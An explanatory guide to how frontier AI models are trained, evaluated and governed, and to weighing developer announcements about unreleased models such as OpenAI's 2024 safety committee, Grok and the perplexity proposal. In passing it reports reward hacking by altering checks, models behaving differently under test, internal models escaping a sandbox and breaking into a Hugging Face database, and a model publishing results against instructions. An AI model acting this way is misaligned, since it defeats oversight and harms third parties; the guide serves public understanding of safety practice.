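# AI models announced while still in training: what developers say about safety, and how to check it

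## How a frontier model is trained and when its risks are tested

Companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, often talk publicly about the next one months before anyone outside can use it. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a board committee on safety and security in May 2024, it confirmed that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*. In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spoke about a model whose training had not started. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company had moved the first stage of training from November to January to strengthen its safety and security measures. Announcements like these usually include a claim about how the company will test the model or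 what would make it stop. How much such a claim is worth depends on what existed when the company made it, and "in training" can describe very different things.

### From pre-training to general release

Training starts with pre-training, the largest stage. A model is an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which software adjusts repeatedly so that the model gets better at predicting text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, leaked data suggest about 25,000 chips running for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Engineers save the weights at intervals as versions called checkpoints. Nobody does practical work with the model yet, and researchers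 run it mainly to check whether training is going well, so the risks are few. However, a thief could copy the weights, and Mathur reports that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters partly to prevent this. The model may also absorb dangerous knowledge from its training data, so developers try to filter such material out beforehand.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, people or software score the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. This stage gives a model much of its skill at writing a program, running it, reading the error message and trying again. By October 2025, Transformer reported, the cost of the stages after pre-training was becoming comparable to that of pre-training itself. Because the model now acts, developers confine it to sealed computing environments called sandboxes. One risk is that it finds a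 way out. Another is "reward hacking", which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes as a model finding ways to collect high rewards without achieving the intended outcome. For example, a model that earns points when its program passes a set of checks may learn to alter the checks.

Developers test models during training. Bengio and colleagues describe a company applying some training, testing the resulting checkpoint, then training and testing again until the results meet its specifications. The company's own evaluation staff, and sometimes invited outsiders, have access to the models at this stage. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that these models can be more dangerous than the eventual product, because researchers often test "helpful-only" variants, which lack the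 public version's guardrails. If such a model were stolen or escaped, it would have few restraints.

Internal deployment begins when employees use a model for practical work, which can be long before any customer sees it. OpenAI staff can give a model at this stage access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The model could then leak confidential data or bypass security restrictions, and an employee with bad intentions could use it against others. A slower danger arises because companies use their current models to build the next ones. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the company's internal code. A model with that role could corrupt experiments or hide unwelcome results. Transformer notes that small acts of this kind are hard to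 catch in research because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Anthropic has since adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for capability research on the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

In a limited release, the developer first gives the model to selected outsiders. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricted its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities, then opened it to the public on July 9, 2026. Misuse by customers becomes possible during a limited release, but the customers are few and the developer knows who they are. After general release, anyone with an account can try to use the model for crime, at a scale no test team can imitate. If the developer publishes the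 weights for download, it cannot recall the copies.

These stages overlap. Staff may be working with one checkpoint while RL continues on another, so a company can truthfully describe a model as "in training" while hundreds of its employees use it every day. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the sequence into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

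### What a test measures

A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before release. Suppose a company wants to know whether its unfinished model could break into computer networks. It builds 100 practice networks, hides a file in each, and decides in advance to treat a model that retrieves 50 or more files as dangerous. A checkpoint from March retrieves 22 files, and one from May, after more RL, retrieves 41.

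The May version looks safely below the danger line, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, the 100 networks are only a sample of those the model might meet. For 41 successes in 100, the usual 95% margin of error runs from about 31 to 51, which includes the danger line. Second, the testers may not have tried hard enough. With better tools and ten attempts at each network instead of one, the same checkpoint might retrieve 63 files, with no change to its weights. A low score therefore means little unless one knows how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, which evaluators call "elicitation". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, includes full elicitation among the things that developers' safety policies have in common.

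All of this concerns what the model *can* do. Finding out whether it *tends* to break into networks unasked takes a different test. Testers might give the model 1,000 ordinary programming jobs in which breaking into a neighbouring server would be a shortcut, but the instructions forbid it. If the model took the shortcut in 4 jobs, the rate would be 0.4%. At that rate, if the company's staff gave the model 50,000 such jobs a day, the expected number of break-ins would be 200 a day. Even if the model didn't break in during any of the 1,000 test jobs, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 150 break-ins a day.

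The company also needs to know whether its *safeguards* work. For example, it could hire testers to make 200 attempts at getting the finished product, with its filters in place, to help with an attack, and perhaps 6 would succeed. For a model still in the laboratory, the safeguard to test is containment. OpenAI says it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside its research systems.

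A company can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so the claim "we tested the model for cyber risk" is incomplete unless it specifies which test. A very capable model may be acceptable to release if it behaves well and the filters work, while a less capable one that ignores instructions may be a poor choice to connect to the company's own code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He ties the risk of misuse to the safeguards and how developers test them, and the risk of losing control to how carefully developers train a model and how well they can look inside it.

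A model's behaviour in tests may not match its behaviour in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If the model in the example behaved better because the 1,000 jobs looked like a test, then 4 is an underestimate, and running more jobs of the same kind would not correct it.

### Where the results go

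The public usually learns of test results through the system card (some developers call it a model card), the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It normally appears at release. OpenAI, for example, committed in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publishing its findings with each frontier release. Before release, outsiders have little to check a developer's announcement against. The system card is also the developer's own account, and a careful reader will want to know which checkpoints the tests covered.

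The developer's response to the results depends on its safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a document in 2025. Most such commitments remain voluntary, and the decisions stay largely inside the company. Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the outcome. The group bases its recommendations on a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether the model has crossed a dangerous level of ability, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the design of the protections and whether they work.

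That dangerous level is called the capability threshold, and the 50-file line in the invented test is a crude example. Real thresholds can apply to different stages of the work. OpenAI says its "High" threshold requires sufficient safeguards before deployment, while its "Critical" threshold also requires them during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. A company that announces a model as possibly "Critical" is therefore describing a risk during development as well as after release. Developers sometimes add safeguards without proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025 several of them released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues report.

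An outside evaluator is an organization other than the developer that tests the model, such as METR or the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its findings are valuable because its staff have no product to launch, but they can test only the version they receive, in the time they have and with the access the developer allows. Testing a filtered model for several days supports weaker conclusions than testing a helpful-only variant for several weeks. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, could also watch how staff apply the safety rules day to day. Mathur reports that Amodei wants legislation to require both independent testing and embedded evaluators.

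### The model in the announcement is unfinished

Suppose the company whose May checkpoint retrieved 41 files tells the press in June that its next model is, on the tests so far, below the danger line. The statement is true, but it describes only the May checkpoint, which nobody outside the company will ever use. RL continues until August. The company then trains the model to refuse harmful requests in September, adds filters and tools in October, and releases the result in November.

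Because of this gap, early tests can overstate or understate the risks of the released product. More training and better tools tend to raise capability, so a reassuring early result may no longer hold. Refusal training and filters can lower the risk of misuse, so an alarming early result may not apply to the product. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, accounted for this difference. It called for staff to score each model once after training and again after they had tried to reduce the risks, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. The interval between training and release can also be long. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 after training ended, according to ITPro.

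The released version may differ from every version anybody tested. A developer can run another round of training after the last evaluation. It can also combine models, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a system of several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Updates continue after release. Small changes may make no practical difference, and repeating every test after each one would be very expensive, but before release the developer is nearly always the one who judges which changes are small.

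### Attention moves to training and internal use

For most of their short history, these policies focused on a model's release, because a model that only its makers could use seemed unlikely to hurt anybody else. But in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content. Transformer reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such internal failures to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight onto people who were not on board.

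In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* said only that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". By August the company required stronger evidence, throughout training, that its models behaved as intended and responded to human oversight. It also acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools, and made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning training and evaluations with tools on models at or above the level of Sol, a version of GPT-5.6. Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some training that year. In November, according to Mathur, Amodei proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks before they begin training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and would let regulators block either step.

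Outsiders have much less information at these earlier stages. Customers and independent researchers can test a released model, so its faults tend to become public. An unreleased OpenAI model posted its benchmark results on the code-sharing site GitHub despite instructions to keep them private. Transformer estimates that the public learned of this at least ten weeks later. In the meantime, OpenAI had publicly celebrated the model's mathematical ability.

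## Reading the announcement: what is claimed and what can be checked

An announcement about an unfinished model usually mixes several kinds of statement, sometimes in one sentence: reports of what the company has done, predictions of what the model will do, promises of testing, and statements of the company's beliefs. Evidence against one of these often has no bearing on the others, so a careful reader separates them before judging any.

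### Five kinds of statement

A *status claim* is a factual statement, such as "training has begun" or "we are not training a successor". It is false if it didn't match the facts on the day it was made, but the evidence is mostly inside the company, in computer logs and dated checkpoints. Outsiders may see some of it years later, through a leak or a court case. The word "training" is also ambiguous, so a company that has run small trials but has not started the full pre-training run could honestly say that training has begun or that it hasn't.

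A *capability forecast* is a prediction of what a model will be able to do. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company aimed to complete a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. A forecast fails if the model tests below the stated level when the date arrives. Many forecasts have no date or no level, and a phrase like "our most capable model yet" fits almost any successor. A forecast also can't be tested if the model is never released, as with Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth.

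A *promise about process* concerns how the company will work, for example that a committee will review the model or that outsiders will test it. Proof that the company skipped the step would show that it broke the promise. Some steps leave public evidence, such as a report or an outside evaluator's confirmation that they had access, but others leave none. In October 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said that some logs from Grok's reinforcement learning read as if somebody were holding a gun to the model's head. The Russian article *Пытать суперинтеллект — не лучшая затея. Он может захотеть отомстить* (2026) reports that he promised his team would use the technique much more carefully. Outsiders don't know how carefully the team used it before, so they can't tell whether anything has changed.

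A *conditional promise* has the form "we will not proceed unless". *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls these if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development if necessary. In the paper's example, X is the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is that consumers have no easy way to get that help from the model. To show a breach, a critic must establish that the model had the capability, the protections were missing and the company went ahead anyway. The capability is very hard to establish if the company tests weakly or keeps the results to itself. Some conditions are also easy to meet. The safety review that OpenAI requires between stages is a real condition, but a reader also needs to know what result would make a model fail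 it.

A *statement of values* expresses what the company cares about. No event can refute it, although a critic can point to conduct that fits it badly. In a post for the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) said it was proud to build and release models that are "industry-leading on both capabilities and safety". OpenAI didn't name a measure or a rival that would let readers test "industry-leading" as a comparison.

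The most useful sentence in an announcement is a promise that says who will do what by when, and whose result outsiders can see. Suppose a company says, "By 1 March METR will have had two weeks with a version of the model without refusal training, and METR will publish its findings without our approval." In March anyone can see whether METR published, and METR can confirm how long it had and which version it received. "We will work closely with outside experts on safety" leaves out all of these details. The company may keep this promise conscientiously, but outsiders won't be able to tell. A checkable promise can still be unimportant, such as a promise to publish a blog post on Friday.

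### OpenAI's announcement of 28 May 2024

OpenAI (2024) used nearly all of these forms in a short post. It began with the status claim that the board had that day set up a Safety and Security Committee. Bret Taylor chaired it, and he led it together with the chief executive, Sam Altman, and two other board members, Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo. The committee would make recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions". This was a modest promise about process, because the committee could only advise, and all four of its leaders already sat on the board that would receive the advice.

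The next sentence contained two claims. OpenAI said it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", and that it expected "the resulting systems" to bring it to the next level of capabilities on the path to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people). The first claim was probably true, but OpenAI didn't give the model's name, start date or stage of training. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it has "recently begun training its next frontier model"* pointed out that "recently" is flexible and the model could have been GPT-5 or even its successor. The second claim, the forecast, was even weaker because OpenAI didn't define "next level" or set a deadline. It also avoided tying the forecast to one product by writing "systems" in the plural.

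OpenAI then made two statements of values. It repeated the previous week's line about industry-leading models and said that it welcomed "a robust debate at this important moment".

The committee would then spend 90 days evaluating and developing OpenAI's processes and safeguards, and share its recommendations with the board. Counting from 28 May, the deadline was 26 August 2024. This promise specified an actor, a task and a date, but outsiders could not see whether the board received the recommendations. After the board's review, OpenAI would publicly share an update on the recommendations it had adopted, "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security". There was no date for this update, and the quoted phrase let the company decide how much to reveal. The promise also covered only adopted recommendations, so the public might never hear of any that the board rejected.

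At the end of the post, OpenAI named five employees who would join the committee: Aleksander Madry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman, Matt Knight and Pachocki. It also said it would consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity official Rob Joyce.

OpenAI did not promise in the post that any finding would lead it to interrupt the training it had just announced or hold back the model. Because OpenAI announced a new safety committee and a new model together, readers could easily have assumed that the committee had power over the model.

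The membership drew criticism immediately. PBS News' *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training* described the committee as "filled with company insiders". Earlier that month Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team on long-term AI risks, had resigned and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. His co-leader Ilya Sutskever had also left, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Morris (2024) wrote in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that, given those complaints, Altman's place on the committee could attract scrutiny. PBS News noted that OpenAI didn't address the controversy in its post beyond welcoming debate. During the 90 days, senators sent the company a letter (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024) that listed OpenAI's "fidelity to its public promises" among the things the public needed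 to be able to trust, and asked for answers by 13 August.

### What OpenAI adopted in September

The public update came on 16 September 2024, 111 days after the announcement and 21 days after the review period ended. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) confirms that the committee completed its 90-day review and reported to the board, but gives no date for the report, so an outsider can't establish whether the committee met its deadline. OpenAI did keep its promise of a public update, for which it had set no deadline.

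OpenAI said it was adopting recommendations in five areas. The clearest change was that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June. Altman had left (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), and the new list also omitted Taylor and the five employees. "Independent" here means independent of OpenAI's management, since the members still sat on OpenAI's board.

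The committee also gained the power, together with the full board, to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. This added the kind of condition that was missing in May, but OpenAI didn't say how serious a concern had to be to justify a delay. It also didn't promise to disclose delays, so the public might not be able to tell whether the committee had used this power.

The other four areas were less definite. On security, OpenAI planned more staff for round-the-clock monitoring and tighter internal limits on information, and it was "carefully evaluating" an industry body for sharing news of cyber threats. On transparency, it would look for more ways to explain its safety work. On outside collaboration, it would explore more opportunities for independent testing. The firmest item there was an earlier agreement, made in August according to Quartz, under which OpenAI and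 Anthropic would give the US government access to new models before and after release. OpenAI would also build a single safety framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", which the committee would approve, but it set no date for this. In a progress report for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) restated the committee's authority to delay releases and described an update to its Preparedness Framework as still "forthcoming".

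OpenAI did not wait for the review before launching products. It released GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, in July. On 12 September, four days before the public learned what the committee had recommended, it released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said the committee had reviewed the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of the model's safety evaluations. It didn't say whether the committee did this before the launch or could have stopped the launch.

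In its September post, OpenAI presented the new membership as the result of the review and did not mention that critics had objected to insiders on the committee. Reuters' *OpenAI's safety committee to oversee security practices as an independent body* (2024) likewise attributed the change to the committee's own recommendations. Whether the critics influenced those recommendations isn't public, but the new arrangement removed the chief executive and the staff, whom the critics had objected to.

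### Saying that a model is not in training

Developers may also say that a model is not in training. In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The Verge reported Altman's response at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event in April. He said an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and that the company "won't for some time". In May he told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to start within the next six months. In November, almost exactly six months later, the Financial Times reported him as saying that the company was working on GPT-5, with no date for its release.

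These statements are consistent, because "working on" a model can mean designing it and collecting data, long before pre-training. But the April denial was narrower than many people took it to be. In the same answer, Altman said OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised their own safety issues. That work could continue whether or not OpenAI had started on GPT-5. OpenAI also chooses its models' names, so it could train a large model and decide later whether to call it GPT-5.

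Altman made a different denial in October 2025, saying that OpenAI was not hiding models. According to The Decoder, he acknowledged prototypes and components in testing, but said there was no complete internal system significantly more advanced than the public ones. To refute this, someone would need to show that a more advanced system existed on that date, and that it was both "complete" and "significantly" more advanced, terms that are open to dispute. It is best to read a denial literally and ask what a company could be doing while the denial remained true.

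### Musk's running commentary on Grok

OpenAI's 2024 announcement was a prepared text. News about Grok tends to come from Musk's posts on X, often several in a week and with far more technical detail. The company that makes Grok has also changed its name, which makes its record harder to search. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The unit was called SpaceXAI by the summer, when Peers's *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* reported the introduction of Grok 4.5. It was called SpaceXSI by the end of November, when Engadget published *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

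Musk said in 2025 that the training of Grok 5 would begin that September, according to Particle.news' *Musk Unveils Colossus 2, a Gigawatt-Scale xAI Supercomputer to Train Grok 5*. R&D World noted that the planned launch at the end of 2025 did not happen. According to *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026), an article on the site of the software vendor CometAPI, xAI confirmed in January 2026 that the model was in training, and Musk told investors on a SpaceX earnings call in August that it would come out before the end of the year. On 10 November he predicted that Grok 5 "should exceed" Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. That would be January or February 2027, which suggests that the schedule was slipping again, although the model could still come out in December and improve afterwards.

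The smaller versions have followed a similar course. On 14 September 2026 Musk said that Grok 4.8, a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, would finish training that week and start reinforcement learning (IT之家, *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿*, 2026). Grok 4.7, which he had promised for 12 September, was running a few days late, probably because training had penalised long answers too heavily, so the model gave up early on hard tasks and didn't check its work properly. Eight weeks later Musk wrote that pre-training of Grok 4.8 was finished and that the model was "in RL and the evals are starting to climb" (The News International, *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*). Cleaning the training data and rewriting the software had taken extra time. He also promised a "soft rollout" to some users later that week.

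Outsiders can measure delays from dates like these, but the technical details are much harder to use. In April 2026 Musk listed seven models in training at once on the company's Colossus 2 supercomputer, according to Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026). One generated images, and the other six had 1, 1.5, 6 or 10 trillion parameters. None had 2.5 trillion, so Grok 4.8 may have started training later, or one of the six may have changed size. Outsiders cannot trace a particular run from Musk's list to a product.

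Musk's capability forecasts deserve less weight than his dates. In September he said that Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable, that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available, and that Grok 5 would reach AGI, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). He gave no test for the AGI claim. In November he said that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Opus 5.5. He published no scores for that remark, but it is more believable because a company head has little reason to understate his own product.

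The public can learn a good deal about schedules and software from these statements, but almost nothing about risk. Apart from the October promise about reinforcement learning, they contain no safety test, threshold or condition for stopping.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal of November 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Pachocki that includes measurements of the company's pre-training progress for models from GPT-3.5 onward. Companies rarely release such measurements. The essay proposes that developers use the same measurement to agree on limits.

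Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. Models process text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position in a text, the model gives a probability to each token that might come next. If a text has $N$ tokens, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that really came in position $i$, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\,\text{log-perplexity}}$$

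Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.15, so the perplexity is about 3.2. This is roughly equivalent to choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. A better model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. Its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is about 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens.

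OpenAI reports log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. The table gives Pachocki's figures and the ordinary perplexity calculated from them, assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
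| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model that solved open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | "groundbreaking results" |
| Expected next range | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | new abilities of an unknown kind |

The last row is a capability forecast. Pachocki says he does not know what the new abilities will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also says nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which score. So the number may help to show that new abilities are likely, but not whether they will be dangerous.

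It has several problems as a common yardstick. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of the training data. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the measurement. Developers also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the word "training" a probability of 0.25. If one treats it as a single token, its log-perplexity on that word is 1.39. If the other splits it into "train" and "ing", and gives the ending a probability of 1, its average over the two tokens is 0.69. The second model looks far better, although both predict the word equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides by the size of the text instead of the number of tokens.

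Perplexity also covers only pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without reducing perplexity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saw this in OpenAI's own graph: GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and is much more capable. A cap on perplexity would have permitted nearly all of that progress. The graph may also help identify the model that OpenAI announced in May 2024. By thezvi's reading, GPT-4.5 was the one exception to the flat stretch, so if "training" in that announcement meant pre-training, GPT-4.5 seems the best candidate. This is an inference, and OpenAI may have had runs that never became products.

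Within a day, with OpenAI's permission, Microsoft's Suleyman reported that the company's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He said the figures were directly comparable because both companies split text in the same way (IT之家, *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议*). This showed that two companies can use the same measure, but it did not verify OpenAI's figures, since Microsoft tested its own model.

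Pachocki's proposal for limits was less developed than his data. He wanted developers to commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached "a certain concrete milestone". One example was a successor to the current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In November 2026 this was only a suggestion, though it would become a conditional promise if companies agreed to it. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stressed that the essay announced no agreement and no rule in force, and that the 0.68–0.70 range was an extrapolation, not the proposed ceiling. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes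 Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, added that he did not say what the milestone was, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

"People must remain in control of the future" appeared eight days later, and NDTV Profit (2026) attributes it to Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In it, OpenAI proposed two principles for the industry. There should be limits on how smart superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control, and called this a commitment that every frontier laboratory should make.

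For now, this is a statement of values, though it sounds like a conditional promise. OpenAI did not say what surrendering control would look like or who would decide that it was about to happen, and a company could build almost anything while sincerely believing that people were still in control. Altman called the plan for limits "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

The same text describes one step that anybody can check. OpenAI said it had decided to publish its "perplexity progress over time" despite the commercial sensitivity, and the figures are public. Confirming that they are correct would take an outside evaluator with access to the models and the test text. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has promised to keep publishing them, since "over time" could mean the history it has already released or regular updates. A stronger commitment would be to publish every new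 base model's score on the same text within, say, 30 days of the end of pre-training, with METR confirming the result.

### Why companies speak before they have a product

Sometimes a company gives its reasons. Pachocki wrote that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The 30 November text complains that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and mentions the "real competitive cost" of pausing work in September. So influencing rivals is a stated purpose. It is conjecture that a company which has just slowed down would benefit if everyone else did too, although the incentive is obvious.

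Governments are another documented audience. OpenAI wrote its May 2024 and February 2025 posts for international summits, and Karnofsky notes that sixteen companies had announced plans to establish safety frameworks by the time of the Paris meeting. Altman linked the perplexity figures to the standards that companies had agreed to develop under the White House accords. A summit gives a company a deadline for an announcement, so the company may make a commitment it has not yet worked out in detail.

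Criticism and rumours can also prompt companies to talk about models in training. Altman's 2023 denial was a direct response to the open letter. The Decoder judged that OpenAI's May 2024 announcement was "likely" a response to two weeks of criticism from departing safety researchers. The timing fits, but OpenAI never confirmed it. News of the next model was also already circulating. Microsoft's chief technology officer had shown a slide of an unnamed OpenAI model due in 2024, and an OpenAI researcher presented a similar graph in Paris with the label "GPT-Next". OpenAI may have preferred to break the news itself, but that is a guess. It may also have hoped the announcement would help with recruitment. This is plausible because the company had just lost several well-known researchers, but it is also a guess, and OpenAI mentioned no vacancies in the post.

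Readers can often tell that a statement was made to investors, but not why the company made it. Musk gave the end-of-year date for Grok 5 on an earnings call, and SpaceX named the supercomputer training the model in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Misleading statements in such filings carry legal risk, which can make a company more careful there than on a blog. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive publicly urged the industry to "pace the frontier". Thezvi reports that Anthropic told investors, in the document for its stock market listing, that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

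## Finding the safety promises that already apply

OpenAI's announcement of 28 May 2024 gave no condition for interrupting the training it announced, but the company had published one five months earlier in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, OpenAI gave each model a risk score that took its safeguards into account. It would release only models that scored "medium" or below and continue developing only those that scored "high" or below, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). Development therefore had to stop if a model received the top score, "critical". OpenAI had also signed a set of international commitments in Seoul a week before the announcement.

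To find out which safety promises applied on the day of an announcement, a reader needs to look up four things: the version of each document in force that day, the event that triggers the duty (training, internal deployment or release), the person who decides, and any clause that lets the developer withdraw. Developers often put a new text at the old web address, so dated copies in a web archive can help identify the right version. If a developer revises its rules while a model is in training, it is fair to judge each step by the rules in force on that day, but the record should also include the revision.

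### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI would test a model for dangerous capabilities during training, at least every time the model's effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, has no such interval. OpenAI promises to test every covered model, including some agents that only its own staff use, before deployment. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it will choose a checkpoint to test during development. The old interval does not appear in any of the twelve entries in Version 2's change log, so readers have to compare the two versions to notice that it has gone.

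OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels in version 2, on the grounds that they had played no part in its practical work. The two remaining levels apply to three kinds of ability:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
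| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

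The requirements at the High level vary by category. A model with High ability in biology needs protections against misuse before outsiders can use it. A High cyber model also needs protections against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. For a model that reaches High only in self-improvement, the framework lists just security controls, such as limits on who can reach the weights.

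At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is the framework's strongest promise about models in training. Taken literally, the halt could end as soon as OpenAI had written the standard, but another passage requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, and OpenAI judges whether they do. In April 2025 OpenAI had not written the Critical standard and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it first applied the level on 1 September 2026, to Astra, using the April 2025 definition.

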